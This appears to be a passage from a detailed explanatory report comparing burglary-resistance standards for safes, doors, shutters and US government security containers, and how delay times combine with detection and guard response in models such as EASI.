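The basic values are subjective, as ESSA concedes. Nobody has measured the 25 RU assigned to a building hammer, because there is nothing to measure it against. If the hammer's basic value had been 10 in the worked example, the two-minute attack with it would have scored 34 RU instead of 49, and the hammer would have replaced the drill as the safe's worst threat.

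The weights also reflect an average burglary. Noise is a much greater risk to a burglar in a block of flats than in an isolated warehouse over a holiday weekend, but a tool's coefficient is the same in both places. If much of a safe's score comes from loud tools, the warehouse owner gets less protection than the grade suggests.

An older grade may also overstate how well a safe resists newer tools. According to Chubbsafes, laboratories that tried such tools before the 2019 revision found that some models of high-grade safe would lose as many as two grades, so a grade V safe might protect only to grade III. The individual results are confidential, and Chubbsafes, as a safe maker, has an interest in persuading customers to replace old safes. Still, the committee thought the problem serious enough to write a second, optional tool list. Because the list is optional, manufacturers can still sell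 safes with the same grade number as before without testing them against the newer tools.

ESSA replies that weighted scores make different attacks comparable. A laboratory can rank a quiet attack lasting an hour against a loud one lasting ten minutes, and a manufacturer can estimate from one test how much thicker a wall must be to reach the next grade. ESSA isn't neutral, since Falko Adomat, who wrote its paper, is also the contact that DIN names for the draft of the next edition. But the argument is good, and a test that only counts minutes also depends on judgement. Someone had to decide that a TL-30 tester may use a power saw but not a torch, and that decision affects the rating at least as much as a basic value of 25.

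People can also correct the written weights later. The laboratory has to record the tools and operating times of every attack. If a committee decides that building hammers have become easier to get, anyone with the test report can put the new basic value into the formula and recalculate the scores without another test. But if the testers never had a tool, such as a thinner disc, nobody can calculate from the old report how fast it would cut through the door, so the laboratory has to attack another sample.

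## How do door standards describe the burglar?

Testers who attack a safe under EN 1143-1 choose from a long list of tools, and the score depends on which ones they use. In European tests of doors and windows, by contrast, each class represents a kind of burglar, and the testers get the tools and time that burglar would probably have. The classes come from EN 1627, *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). According to a note in the standard, they correspond to "known methods of attack currently used by burglars".

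The resistance classes (RC) run from RC1 to RC6. Bern University of Applied Sciences tests doors and windows, and its *Testing services for burglary resistance* describes the burglar assumed for each class. The times below come from Sitec's *What is burglary resistance?*, a manufacturer's guide.

| Class | The burglar | Tools added at this class | Resistance time (minutes) | Total test time (minutes) |
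|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Opportunist with no information about the door's strength; has little time and avoids noise | Kicks, shoulder charges, simple small tools | – | – |
| RC2 | Opportunist with little information; has little time and avoids noise | Screwdrivers, pliers, wedges, small handsaws | 3 | 15 |
| RC3 | Opportunist with some information; has to consider time and noise, takes limited risks | Crowbar, small hammer, hand drill | 5 | 20 |
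| RC4 | Experienced; expects a good haul and worries less about noise | Heavy hammer, axe, chisels, battery drill | 10 | 30 |
| RC5 | Very experienced and well prepared; takes high risks | Electric drill, jigsaw, angle grinder with a disc of up to 125 mm | 15 | 40 |
| RC6 | Very experienced and very well prepared; not worried about noise | Splitting maul, heavier power tools, angle grinder with a disc of up to 230 mm | 20 | 50 |

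Across the six profiles, burglars with better tools also have more knowledge and time, and tolerate more noise and risk. No profile describes a burglar with an angle grinder and only two minutes, or one with a screwdriver and a whole night.

*Resistance time* is similar to UL's net working time but includes tool changes of less than five seconds, such as swapping a screwdriver for a crowbar. *Total test time* also includes rests, longer tool changes, and the time the team spends inspecting the damage and deciding what to do next. An RC2 test can therefore include up to 12 minutes of pauses in addition to the tester's three minutes of work.

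The longer time limits how long the test can run. For RC2, the test shows only that the door resisted three minutes of work, but Sitec prints the two times as "3 – 15 min", which a buyer could easily take to mean that the door holds for somewhere between three and 15 minutes.

### How testers play the burglar

EN 1630, CEN's companion standard of the same title (2021), sets the rules for the manual attack. The team must have at least two members who can carry out the attack and at least one who can record it for the report. Only one person attacks in each test. The attackers must be fit, alert and "well-motivated to maintain a sustained burglary attack". They need to know how manufacturers build burglar-resistant products and how burglars currently work, and they should have opportunities to exchange experience with the police. They should use reasonable but not excessive force, in keeping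 with the attack that the class represents.

The manufacturer supplies the door or window in a frame, with the largest gap around it that the installation instructions permit. Before the attack, the team releases any latch or bolt that a burglar could release from outside without a key or tool. The laboratory films the whole test.

CEN's final draft of EN 1630 (2009) divides the attack into two stages. In the *pre-test*, the team looks for weak spots by trying the tools specified for the product's resistance class on five areas: the locking parts, the moving parts, the body, the hardware, and whatever holds the glass or panels in place. The team spends at least a quarter of the resistance time on each area. For an RC3 door, that is at least 75 seconds per area, or over six minutes in total. In the *main test*, the tester attacks the weak spots with the most effective tools and tries to force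 the door open or make a hole large enough for a person to get through.

The published version of that edition, CEN's *EN 1630:2011* (2011), defines the hole by three shapes: a rectangle of 400 by 250 mm, an ellipse of 400 by 300 mm, and a circle 350 mm across. The product fails if any one of these shapes can pass through it within the resistance time. Each has an area of about 150 square inches, 25 times that of the hole that fails a TL-30 safe. The larger size makes sense for a door, which has to keep people out, but a burglar may be able to reach through a much smaller hole and turn a handle on the inside. The 2021 edition therefore has a separate test for products that someone inside can unlock without a key. Even an RC1 product has to resist this attack for three minutes.

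The RC2 burglar BFH describes knows little about the door. The testers know how such doors work and have already spent longer on the pre-test than the main attack will last, so the burglar would probably need more than three minutes with the same tools. But if he has a crowbar, the RC2 test doesn't show how long the door would last.

### What the class doesn't cover

EN 1630 does not directly cover lock picking. Door locks, like safe locks, have grades under separate standards. According to BSI's British edition of EN 1630 (2021), the British committee voted against the door standards partly because it thought they neglected attacks on locks. The test also excludes surreptitious attacks on electric and electronic parts. It does not cover the access control system that controls when an electric lock opens, although EN 1627 notes that the signal between the two needs protection.

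The test also doesn't evaluate how well the product stays fixed to the building. The manufacturer's instructions give guidance on this, but a badly fastened RC4 window might come out of the wall in one piece. The test excludes walls and roofs.

Testers attack the glass in a door only at RC5 and RC6. In classes RC2 to RC4, they may not break through the pane to make an opening. They attack whatever holds it in place, and the glass has to meet a separate class under the glazing standard EN 356. The ten-minute resistance time of an RC4 door therefore doesn't apply to a glass pane in it.

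Two further classes, RC1N and RC2N, have no European requirement for the glass. The laboratory tests an RC2N window with laminated security glass, but the manufacturer may sell it with ordinary glass if the frame holds the pane in the same way. BFH advises using such windows only where a burglar would struggle to reach them, at least three metres above any surface he could stand on and one metre to the side of it.

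### Tools and minutes as separate values

EN 1627 assumes that better-equipped burglars also stay longer. The British door standard LPS 1175 made the same assumption until 2019. Its eight ratings, SR1 to SR8, generally combined stronger tools with longer times. *LPS 1175 Issue 8* (2021), an article by the trade fair International Security Expo, reports that BRE, the organisation behind the standard, concluded that many intruders bring more powerful tools to get in faster, not to work for longer. Manufacturers also couldn't realistically meet the times for the strongest tools, so the top three ratings were hardly usable. The article gives no figures on how long intruders stay, though BRE did consult insurers, police, government and security managers. BRE's conclusion is plausible, since a petrol grinder is loud enough to give a burglar a reason to hurry.

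BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), the current Issue 8.1, gives each product a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, stands for the tools and the number of attackers. The number is the delay in minutes of working time: 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. This makes 48 possible ratings, eight of which correspond to the old ratings.

| Tool kit | Attackers | Tools per attacker (maximum) | Examples of tools | Old rating |
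|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 kg | Knife, pliers, small lever | SR1 = A1 |
| B | 1 | 5 kg | Claw hammer, small hacksaw, 3.6 V drill | SR2 = B3 |
| C | 1 | 10 kg | 700 mm crowbar, short axe, gas torch | SR3 = C5 |
| D | 1 | 20 kg | Sledgehammer, 12 V grinder | SR4 = D10 |
| E | 1 | 25 kg | 18 V grinder, circular saw | SR5 = E10 |
| F | 2 | 25 kg | 36 V power tools, pickaxe | SR6 = F10 |
| G | 2 | 25 kg | Petrol grinder, chainsaw | SR7 = G10 |
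| H | 2 | 25 kg | Oxyacetylene cutter, concrete chainsaw | SR8 = H20 |

BRE Global also attaches a short description of the attack to each kit. Kit A represents an opportunist with easily concealed tools, and kit F represents professionals. Kits D and E share the description "experienced attempts at forced entry", so a buyer has to compare the tool lists to tell them apart.

The weight limit makes testers choose their tools before each attack, as a burglar would when packing a bag. Under LPS 1175, an attacker with kit D can bring a sledgehammer of up to 4.5 kg, but it uses almost a quarter of his weight allowance. If there are two attackers, they pool their tools. EN 1143-1 instead adds points for tools that are hard to carry.

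As in EN 1630, a second limit applies to total time. A three-minute test may last 15 minutes in all, a five-minute test 20 and a ten-minute test 30, the same as in the European classes. The 15- and 20-minute tests may last 45 and 60 minutes, longer than their European counterparts. An attack succeeds if an elliptical block of 400 by 225 mm can pass through the product. For products too small to admit a person, such as key safes, the laboratory uses a cylinder 125 mm across or an object like the one the product protects.

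The rating also depends on how the owner locks the door. BRE Global distinguishes a door with every bolt and lock in use from one that someone has pulled shut. A door that is pulled shut is secured only by bolts that engage automatically or that the person leaving can lock from their side, and it has to reach only A1, one minute against the lightest tools. A D10 door might therefore provide much less than ten minutes if an employee forgets to lock it fully. The manufacturer must not mark the rating where someone on the attack side can see it, which keeps a burglar from using it to choose tools.

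### A jeweller buys a shutter

*A guide to LPS 1175* (Moore, 2021) quotes Richard Flint, a technical manager at BRE, on jewellers who worry about smash-and-grab robbers with sledgehammers. Under the old scale, such a jeweller needed SR4, the first rating whose test included a sledgehammer. But SR4 also required ten minutes of resistance, and these robbers may not be willing to spend more than a few minutes. The jeweller can now ask for D1, D3 or D5.

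Suppose that he expects robbers to give up after four minutes and is comparing two shutters. These test results are invented:

| Shutter | Time against kit C | Time against kit D | Old rating | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 minutes | 40 seconds | SR3 | C5 |
| Second | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | SR3 | D5 |

Both shutters would have been rated SR3 under the old scale, because they resist kit C for five minutes but fail the ten-minute test with kit D. A robber with a sledgehammer gets through the first in 40 seconds, while the second holds for longer than he is willing to stay. The jeweller could have avoided the first shutter by insisting on SR4, but that would have ruled out the second one too, and he would probably have paid for more resistance than he needed. EN 1627 has the same gap. It introduces the heavy hammer at RC4, which requires ten minutes, so no class tests for five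 minutes of resistance to it.

Separate values for tools and time also help an owner who expects an intruder with simple tools but plenty of time. At a remote pumping station, for example, the intruder might have 15 minutes before anyone arrives, so the owner can ask for B15. Under the old ratings, only SR8 covered more than ten minutes, and it also required the door to resist cutting torches and concrete saws.

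The new rating still gives only one combination of tool kit and time. D5 means that the shutter would also hold for five minutes against kit C, since kit D contains all of kit C's tools. It doesn't show how long the shutter would hold against the 18-volt grinder in kit E. The letter also combines the tools with the number of attackers, which a buyer might want to know separately. The tests add a second attacker only with kit F, so no rating covers two people with claw hammers. Any scheme that sorts attackers into classes has this difficulty, including the classes proposed for attackers of AI developers.

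BRE Global doesn't expect there to be products for all 48 combinations of tool kit and time. It thinks an owner who wants ten minutes of resistance to kit F is more likely to install two F5 barriers, one behind the other, than a single F10. Adding the times is reasonable if the burglar has to get through both barriers. The sum may even understate the delay, because the laboratory can select a fresh tool kit for each attack, while a burglar has to carry his tools through the hole in the first barrier.

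According to Moore, 95% of products fail when BRE tests them. BRE sells the tests, and the article doesn't explain how the figure counts products that fail once and pass after a redesign. Even so, the figure suggests that manufacturers are poor judges of how long their products will withstand an attack, which is a reason to require a test rather than accept their estimates.

### A crowd instead of a burglar

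The American standard ASTM F3038, *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), defines a threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. Its main threat is currently a spontaneous mob with readily available hand tools. F3038 keeps the same kind of attacker and varies the length of the attack, unlike EN 1627, whose higher classes are based on more skilled burglars. The Steel Door Institute's *Forced Entry Doors* lists levels of 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, in which six people attack the door with anything from sledgehammers to battering rams.

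Every part of the product has to reach the level, and the manufacturer can't change the design afterwards without a new test. The rules for fixings are stricter in ASTM (2014) than in EN 1630. Under the ASTM definitions, the product fails if the attackers make a large enough opening or if the manufacturer's recommended mounting hardware gives way.

Equal attack times can be misleading when the number of attackers differs. A door rated D15 under LPS 1175 has resisted one person with a sledgehammer for 15 minutes, or 15 man-minutes of work. Six people attacking for 15 minutes could put in as many as 90 man-minutes. They probably can't all swing at the same door at once, so the total is likely lower, but when one tires, another can take over.

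## How do US government containers rate an entry that leaves no trace?

The ratings described so far mostly assume a burglar who doesn't mind leaving damage, but a spy may want to read a classified document and put it back without anyone noticing. The cabinets and vault doors that the US government buys for such documents therefore have separate ratings for entries that leave obvious damage, hidden damage and no trace. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys equipment for federal agencies, writes the specifications. The Defense Department's Lock Program is the GSA's testing authority.

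GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Legal and Letter Size, Uninsulated, Security* (2000) defines each kind of entry by who would notice it afterwards. *Forced entry*, such as prying a drawer open with a crowbar, leaves evidence that a user would readily see. *Covert entry* damages the container or its lock, but the intruder can repair the damage well enough to fool a user, though not a qualified inspector. For example, he might drill a small hole beside the dial, open the lock through it, and then plug and paint the hole. *Surreptitious entry* leaves nothing that even the inspector would find, as when the intruder works out the combination by turning the dial or from an X-ray of the lock.

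The user in these definitions only opens the cabinet, puts papers in or takes them out, and locks it again. GSA assumes he sees and touches the top and front, sees but does not touch the back and sides, and neither sees nor touches the base. A hole in the base could therefore count as covert even if the intruder did little to hide it.

GSA counts it as entry if someone opens a drawer or makes a gap of any size through which material could be taken out. This is stricter than the TL-30 test, which sets a minimum of six square inches for a hole. GSA's rule needs to be stricter because a rolled sheet of paper fits through a very small hole. Under this wording, however, a hole just wide enough for a camera probe wouldn't count if nothing could be taken out through it.

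### Why secrets need all three ratings

The specification doesn't explain why it has three ratings, but they fairly clearly reflect how soon the owner would discover an entry. A jeweller discovers a theft when he opens the safe and finds it empty, but a photographed document is still in its drawer, much as a developer still has its model weights after someone copies them. If the owner knows about the entry, he can change a code, cancel an operation or warn a source; otherwise he goes on relying on a secret that an adversary has read. He finds out about a forced entry the next time he uses the cabinet, a covert one perhaps at the next inspection, and a surreptitious one possibly never.

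The current ratings fit this explanation. The DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets* gives the ratings for Classes 5 and 6, the only classes manufacturers still make, and its *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* gives those for vault doors. The figures for weapons cabinets come from the certification label in GSA's *AA-F-358J*, an earlier edition of the current filing-cabinet specification.

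| Container | Surreptitious entry | Covert entry | Forced entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 cabinet | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | 10 man-minutes |
| Class 5-V or 5-B vault door | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | 10 man-minutes |
| Class 6 cabinet | 20 man-hours | 30 man-minutes | No requirement |
| Class 5-W weapons cabinet | No rating | No rating | 10 man-minutes |

A Class 5 cabinet has to resist surreptitious entry for 120 times as long as forced entry. A Class 6 cabinet doesn't have to resist forced entry, yet GSA approves it for top secret documents (*Class 6 Filing Cabinets*). The requirements for the weapons cabinet are the opposite, because someone who counts the rifles will notice that one is missing, so the cabinet only has to slow down a thief. It carries a warning that it is not for national security information.

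An owner who discovers a theft can make a stolen code worthless by changing it, but can't replace a weapon design so easily. The owner of such a design therefore has more reason to choose Class 5, although its ten man-minutes of resistance are useful only if someone responds quickly.

Old labels can mislead because "surreptitious" included covert entry in products made before October 1990, according to the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*. The old Class 1 was rated for 30 minutes against surreptitious entry, which covered both drilling with a hidden repair and manipulation of the lock. That rating was therefore different from today's 20 man-hours, and much weaker.

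### A vault door is not a vault

Class 5-V and 5-B doors have the same three ratings as a Class 5 cabinet, and the 5-B door also resists bullets. The ratings don't cover the walls. In FED-STD-809D, its standard for opening and repairing containers, GSA (2018) advises technicians who face a jammed vault door to consider going through the wall instead, since this is often faster and the damage costs less to repair. An intruder who doesn't care about leaving damage could also go through the wall.

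Vault walls have separate standards from doors. Agencies build vaults to FED-STD 832 or buy prefabricated ones under GSA's *AA-V-2737*, which provides for continual government tests of the vault's resistance to forced entry. As with the UL vault classes, the owner needs to know the rating of the weakest part. For a spy who wants to avoid notice, that may still be the door, because a hole through a concrete wall is hard to hide from the people who work in the vault.

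### What a man-hour says about several attackers

GSA's ratings count each person's time separately, unlike UL's net working time. Two people working together therefore use up 20 man-hours in ten hours, and a Class 5 cabinet's ten man-minutes in five minutes.

The difference between minutes and man-minutes is easy to miss, partly because official pages use different units. The DoD Lock Program overview lists Class 5 protection in a table as "10 minutes forced entry" and "20 hours surreptitious", while its page on filing cabinets uses man-minutes and man-hours. Two intruders might need only five minutes to force entry, so an owner who relies on guards or alarms should plan for the shorter time.

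The rating is a poor guide to what more than two attackers could do. GSA lets at most two testers work on a cabinet at once, so it has no results for larger groups. Some work is easy to share. If a drawer has a locking bolt on each side, for example, two people could attack one each. But only one person can turn a dial, so a rating of 20 man-hours doesn't show that 20 spies could open the cabinet in an hour.

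A man-hour limit also doesn't specify how many days an attacker can spread the work over. A burglar who has bent a drawer has to finish that night, but someone attempting a surreptitious entry leaves no trace, so he may be able to come back. If his progress carries over, 20 man-hours could mean five nights of four hours each. That would be much easier for a cleaner or a night guard than for an outsider, who would have to get into the building five times.

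### How GSA's testers attack a cabinet

The test rules here come from the 2000 edition of the filing-cabinet specification. The current edition, AA-F-358K, dates from February 2023, according to the DoD Lock Program's *Federal Specifications and Qualified Products Lists (QPL)*, and has the same ratings for Classes 5 and 6.

For surreptitious entry, the testers may use any tools and devices, up to a total of 150 pounds. For covert entry, the same weight limit applies, and the tools must also fit into two cases of 1.5 cubic feet each. The only power tools allowed in the cases are commercially available drills that run on batteries or ordinary office electricity. The testers may also use a small propane or butane torch, but not acetylene, burning bars or explosives. These limits roughly match what two people could carry into an office building without attracting much attention.

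Testers may use only tools without a motor for forced entry, so a Class 5 cabinet's rating of ten man-minutes doesn't show how long it would resist a battery-powered grinder, now a common tool. FED-STD-809D includes a method for opening a Class 5 or 6 filing cabinet that won't open by cutting through the drawer front and the locking bolts with a builder's circular saw and abrasive blades. GSA doesn't say how long this takes, but the method's inclusion in the standard shows that it works. A TL-15 safe is tested with power tools, so it may well be harder to break open than a Class 5 cabinet, even though their time ratings look similar.

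GSA counts more of the testers' time than UL does. The clock starts when they pick up their equipment to approach the cabinet and stops only for rest and safety precautions, so time spent changing or repairing a tool counts. In the invented UL log earlier, 28 of the 50 minutes counted toward the rating. Under GSA's rule at least 42 would, because only the rest period near the end would stop the clock. The specification doesn't state whether the 30 man-minutes for covert entry include the time needed to hide the damage. If they don't, a real intruder would need longer.

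Before the test, the laboratory gets construction drawings and enough time to study the cabinet and develop methods. The testers may try as many methods as they like, and the cabinet fails if any one succeeds within the time limit. They also X-ray it, using any radiation source they think will work. The cabinet fails if the images help them find the combination and get in within 20 man-hours. In another test, they drop the loaded cabinet 30 feet onto concrete, and its contents must stay out of reach.

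GSA also requires a textured finish on the outside, because repairs are harder to hide on a textured surface. The finish makes an intruder more likely to leave a trace that the owner will notice, though it doesn't slow him down.

Manufacturers aren't allowed to watch the test. If their cabinet fails, they can examine it, but GSA decides how to tell them about the failure, and they may need a security clearance to be told. A cabinet that passes goes on the *qualified products list*, the list of models agencies may buy. The government then takes samples from regular production and keeps looking for new methods of entry. If it finds one within the rules of the specification, it removes the model from the list. GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001), which is still in force, then requires the manufacturer to modify the cabinet and qualify again. UL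 normally reviews a listed safe every seven years, so GSA's system should react faster to a new attack, at least for cabinets agencies haven't bought yet.

### What is public about the lock

The cabinet's 20 man-hour rating would be meaningless if someone could manipulate its lock open in an hour. Containers for classified documents therefore generally need an electromechanical combination lock that meets a separate specification, FF-L-2740. The current version, FF-L-2740B, dates from 2011, and GSA last amended it in 2018. GSA's purchasing guide (GSA, 2026) lists two models for replacement orders, the Kaba Mas X-10 and the S&G 2740B.

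The public rules reveal little about how the government tests these locks. The 2000 cabinet specification requires the lock, once mounted in the cabinet, to resist surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours. But it also lets the government test the lock by standards "privileged to the Government", and GSA discloses its special techniques only to people who need to know them. The secrecy makes sense, since a published list of the best ways to open a lock without a trace would be most useful to spies. But outsiders have to take the 20 man-hour figure on trust, because they can't check whether the testers tried a particular attack.

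An approved container may also have an older lock. The National Archives' *GSA Containers & Security* says agencies may keep earlier approved models, including the X-07, X-08 and X-09, but warns that the first two and the early X-09s have outlived their expected life. An agency doesn't have to replace a lock until it fails, and the replacement must then meet FF-L-2740B.

A lock's rating gives no protection against an adversary who has the combination. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees the government's rules on classified information. In June, it prohibited staff from using certain phone and computer apps to generate, convert or store a combination on a device that isn't accredited for the information behind the lock (ISOO, 2026).

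### Labels, inspections and repairs

A container loses its GSA approval if the label on its outside is missing, even if nothing else has changed. The label has red lettering on most new containers and blue lettering on cabinets for computers.

The distinction between covert and surreptitious entry depends on someone inspecting the container. FED-STD-809D requires an inspection before first use and then at intervals set by local policy. Inspectors check every surface, inside and out, for cracked welds, loose panels and camouflaged repairs, and report signs of tampering to the security officer. If an office inspects its cabinets only every few years, a covert entry could go undetected for that long, leaving the owner little better off than after a surreptitious one.

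Legitimate repairs complicate the inspector's job. When a lock jams, a trained technician may drill a hole up to three-eighths of an inch across, within the area the dial ring covers, to open it. On most approved containers, he then drives a carbide-centred steel pin into the hole, welds it on both sides, and fills, sands and repaints the surface until no sign of the hole is visible from outside. For filing cabinets, the government prefers that the technician cut the bolts and replace the whole drawer front. The technician must be a US citizen or other "US person" as defined by law, and must either have the appropriate clearance or work under continuous escort. The person responsible for the documents should be present.

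A good authorised repair thus looks much like a well-hidden covert entry. Inspectors can tell them apart by checking the maintenance record, which must list every repair. Technicians long kept this record on Optional Form 89, which was mandatory despite its name. *New Form!*, a newsletter from the training company MBA USA, reports that Standard Form 89 has replaced it. GSA lets offices keep the record in the locking drawer or with the security office. The security office seems the better place, because an intruder who opened the drawer could add a false repair to a record kept there.

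GSA (2023) replaced FED-STD-809D with FED-STD-809E, which also covers the lock extensions that fit these locks to ordinary doors. The DoD Lock Program still lists the same kinds of authorised changes under the new edition, such as a new lock, original parts or a replacement drawer front.

### How a container loses its approval

If someone opens, repairs or modifies a container in a way the standard doesn't allow, the container loses its approval, and both the outer label and the certification label inside have to come off. GSA can make an exception after reviewing photographs and a description of the work.

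A container can also lose its approval without any damage. Agencies may not use one that has left the control of the government or a cleared contractor because, according to the National Archives page, someone with bad intentions may have had access to it. That person could have altered it and waited for an agency to buy it back. The same concern applies to refurbished cabinets from dealers, however good they look. Only manufacturers on GSA's list may sell approved equipment, and orders normally have to go through GSA's supply system.

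In September 2017, GSA removed the Class 5 cabinets of a manufacturer called Fedsafes from the qualified products list. According to the DoD Lock Program, the cabinets had repeatedly given inconsistent results in periodic tests, and the company hadn't adequately resolved the problems. Agencies could no longer buy them, but those already in offices kept their approval. In a notice of 31 August, ISOO (2026) confirms that they may stay in use until the end-of-service date for their class. Replacing every cabinet would have been expensive, and inconsistent results don't prove that each one is weak. Still, an approval label on a Fedsafes cabinet now gives less assurance than the same label on a model that still passes the tests.

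### The phase-out of black-label containers

The August notice also sets out the current timetable for retiring GSA's oldest equipment, which has black and silver labels and mostly dates from before 1990. The notice replaces five earlier ones, two of which governed the phase-out.

| Black-label equipment | Years of production | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 filing cabinets | 1968–1982 | 1 October 2028 |
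| Class 5 and 6 filing cabinets | 1968–1989 | 1 October 2028 |
| Class 5 map and plan cabinets | 1963–1989 | 1 October 2028 |
| Class 5 and 6 vault doors | 1963–1989 | 1 October 2035 |

Agencies should already have stopped using Class 2 to 4 containers for classified material. Whether a container is on the list depends on its label, so a later cabinet with a black label must also be withdrawn from this use, and nobody can recertify it with a red label.

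The notice gives wear as the main reason for the phase-out. These containers are past their expected lifetime, parts break, many of the manufacturers have closed, and proper spare parts are often unavailable. A rating from a test of a new cabinet in the 1970s is weak evidence of the condition of a lock mechanism after 50 years of daily use. In 2018, FED-STD-809D already forbade repairs to black-label file and map cabinets that a technician had forced open, so a single jammed lock could end a cabinet's service early.

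The deadline for replacing old vault doors is seven years later than the one for old cabinets. ISOO (2022) extended it because replacing a door is costly and complex, and may mean rebuilding the wall around it. The extension is not based on evidence that old doors have aged better than old cabinets.

Before disposing of a black-label container, the agency must search it for classified papers, remove its labels, and take out any restricted electromechanical lock so that the government can recover or destroy the lock. The agency may then use the cabinet for ordinary files, but may not put it into a government programme for reusing equipment. ISOO wants the cabinet eventually to go directly to a recycling facility so that nobody can resell it.

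## How many minutes are enough?

A barrier lasts long enough if guards or police can reach the attacker before he finishes. A 30-minute safe may be enough if they arrive ten minutes after he starts drilling, but it won't stop him if the alarm sounds only when the door opens. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on protecting nuclear material, call this the principle of *timely detection*. According to *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), the response time must be shorter than the time the attacker still needs after the first detection.

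*Response time* runs from the alarm until people who can stop the attack arrive, or a system that can stop it acts. It includes the time spent checking whether the alarm is real and contacting the guards, so it is longer than the drive from the police station. O'Reilly's *Access Delay*, a chapter of a textbook by Sandia's Mary Lynn Garcia, explains that owners usually can't post guards at every valuable object, so they need barriers to delay the attacker until guards arrive.

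Delaying an attacker before the alarm goes off gives responders no extra time. Sandia National Laboratories' course slides, *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), call delay "effective only after detection is accomplished" and recommend putting sensors toward the perimeter and barriers near the target. The National Nuclear Security Administration's course *PPS Design* (2025) still lists "delay after detection" as a principle.

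The kind of sensor also matters. The whole attack on a TL-30 safe's door counts as delay if a vibration sensor reacts to the first touch of the drill, but none of it counts if the only sensor is a switch that reacts when the door opens.

*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design guide, gives an example in which an intruder needs 8 minutes 39 seconds to climb a fence, cross open ground, break through a building door and a hardened inner door, and work in the room for three minutes. If a fence sensor detects him, nearly all of that time is left. If the contact sensor on the inner door is the first to detect him, only the three minutes of work are left. With the same barriers, guards who take five minutes to arrive would be in time only if the fence sensor detected him.

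### A fence, a door and a ten-minute response

Suppose a site has a fence sensor that detects an intruder with probability 0.5 and a door sensor that detects him with probability 0.9. The sensors work independently, and the guards always arrive ten minutes after an alarm. A thief needs 12 minutes to escape with the goods after he passes the fence sensor, and eight minutes after he passes the door sensor.

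The chance of a timely alarm is 0.5, because only the fence sensor gives the guards enough time. The door sensor is much more reliable, but if it is the first to detect the thief, he leaves two minutes before the guards arrive.

The owner now installs a barrier behind the door, and the thief needs four minutes to get through it. That leaves 12 minutes after the door sensor, so an alarm from either sensor is timely. The guards come too late only if both sensors miss the thief, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The chance of a timely alarm is therefore 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

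| Change to the original site | Minutes left after fence sensor | Minutes left after door sensor | Response (minutes) | Chance of a timely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Four-minute barrier outside the fence | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Four-minute barrier between fence and door | 16 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Four-minute barrier behind the door | 16 | 12 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Guards arrive three minutes sooner | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.95 |
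| Fence sensor improved to 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0.9 |

The same barrier adds 45 percentage points in one place and nothing in the other two. A weaker, one-minute barrier behind the door would also add nothing, because nine minutes is still less than ten.

Aragon uses the term *critical detection point* for the last sensor that still leaves enough time for the response. At the original site, this is the fence sensor. The barrier behind the door moves the point inward to the door, so an alarm from the better sensor there now leaves enough time.

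*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) lists three measures of how well a site is protected: the attacker's minimum time, the cumulative probability of detection, and timely detection. The example shows why the first two aren't enough. The cumulative probability of detection is 0.95 even at the original site, but almost half of those detections come too late. A time rating, by contrast, gives a minimum time but no information about detection.

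The calculation is valid only if the sensors are independent. If both run on the same power supply and the thief cuts it, neither will detect him. Even a timely alarm helps only if the guards can stop him when they arrive.

### EASI, or what happens when times vary

Guards don't always take exactly ten minutes to respond. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method that allows for this variation, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which an engineer could run on a programmable calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives new programs and the mathematics.

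The user divides one path to the target into tasks, such as climbing a fence or forcing a door, and enters:

- the probability that each sensor detects the attacker, P(D);
- the probability that an alarm gets through to the guards, P(C);
- the average time for each task and its standard deviation;
- the average response time and its standard deviation.

For each sensor, the probability of an alarm is P(A) = P(D) × P(C). EASI then estimates P(R), the probability that guards alerted by that sensor arrive before the attacker finishes. With three sensors, the probability of interrupting him is

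P(I) = P(A₁)P(R₁) + (1 − P(A₁))P(A₂)P(R₂) + (1 − P(A₁))(1 − P(A₂))P(A₃)P(R₃)

Each later sensor matters only if the earlier ones failed to raise an alarm. With fixed times, P(R) is either 1 or 0. If every alarm gets through, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 for the original site.

To find P(R) when times vary, EASI treats the attacker's remaining time and the response time as independent and normally distributed. The margin between them then has a mean μ, the average remaining time minus the average response time. Its variance σ² is the sum of the two variances. P(R) is the chance that the margin is above zero, which the calculator approximates as

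P(R) = e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

In Bennett and Sasser's first example, a saboteur needs an average of 10.6 minutes to get from the fence to a vital component. The guards respond in four minutes on average, and an alarm reaches them with probability 0.9.

| Sensor | Probability of detection | Average time left (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera covering the yard | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| Outer door | 0.97 | 3.6 |
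| Inner door | 0.97 | 0.1 |

The total delay is more than twice the response time, but the probability of interruption is only 0.35. The two door sensors are excellent, but they react only after the saboteur has gone through each door, which is usually too late. Raising the camera's probability of detection to 0.8 increases the probability of interruption to 0.75. Keeping the original camera but cutting the response time to two minutes increases it to 0.91.

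It may be cheaper to have the outer door's sensor react when the saboteur begins to attack the door instead of when he gets through. The guards would then have another three minutes, and the formula would also give 0.91 without faster guards or a stronger door.

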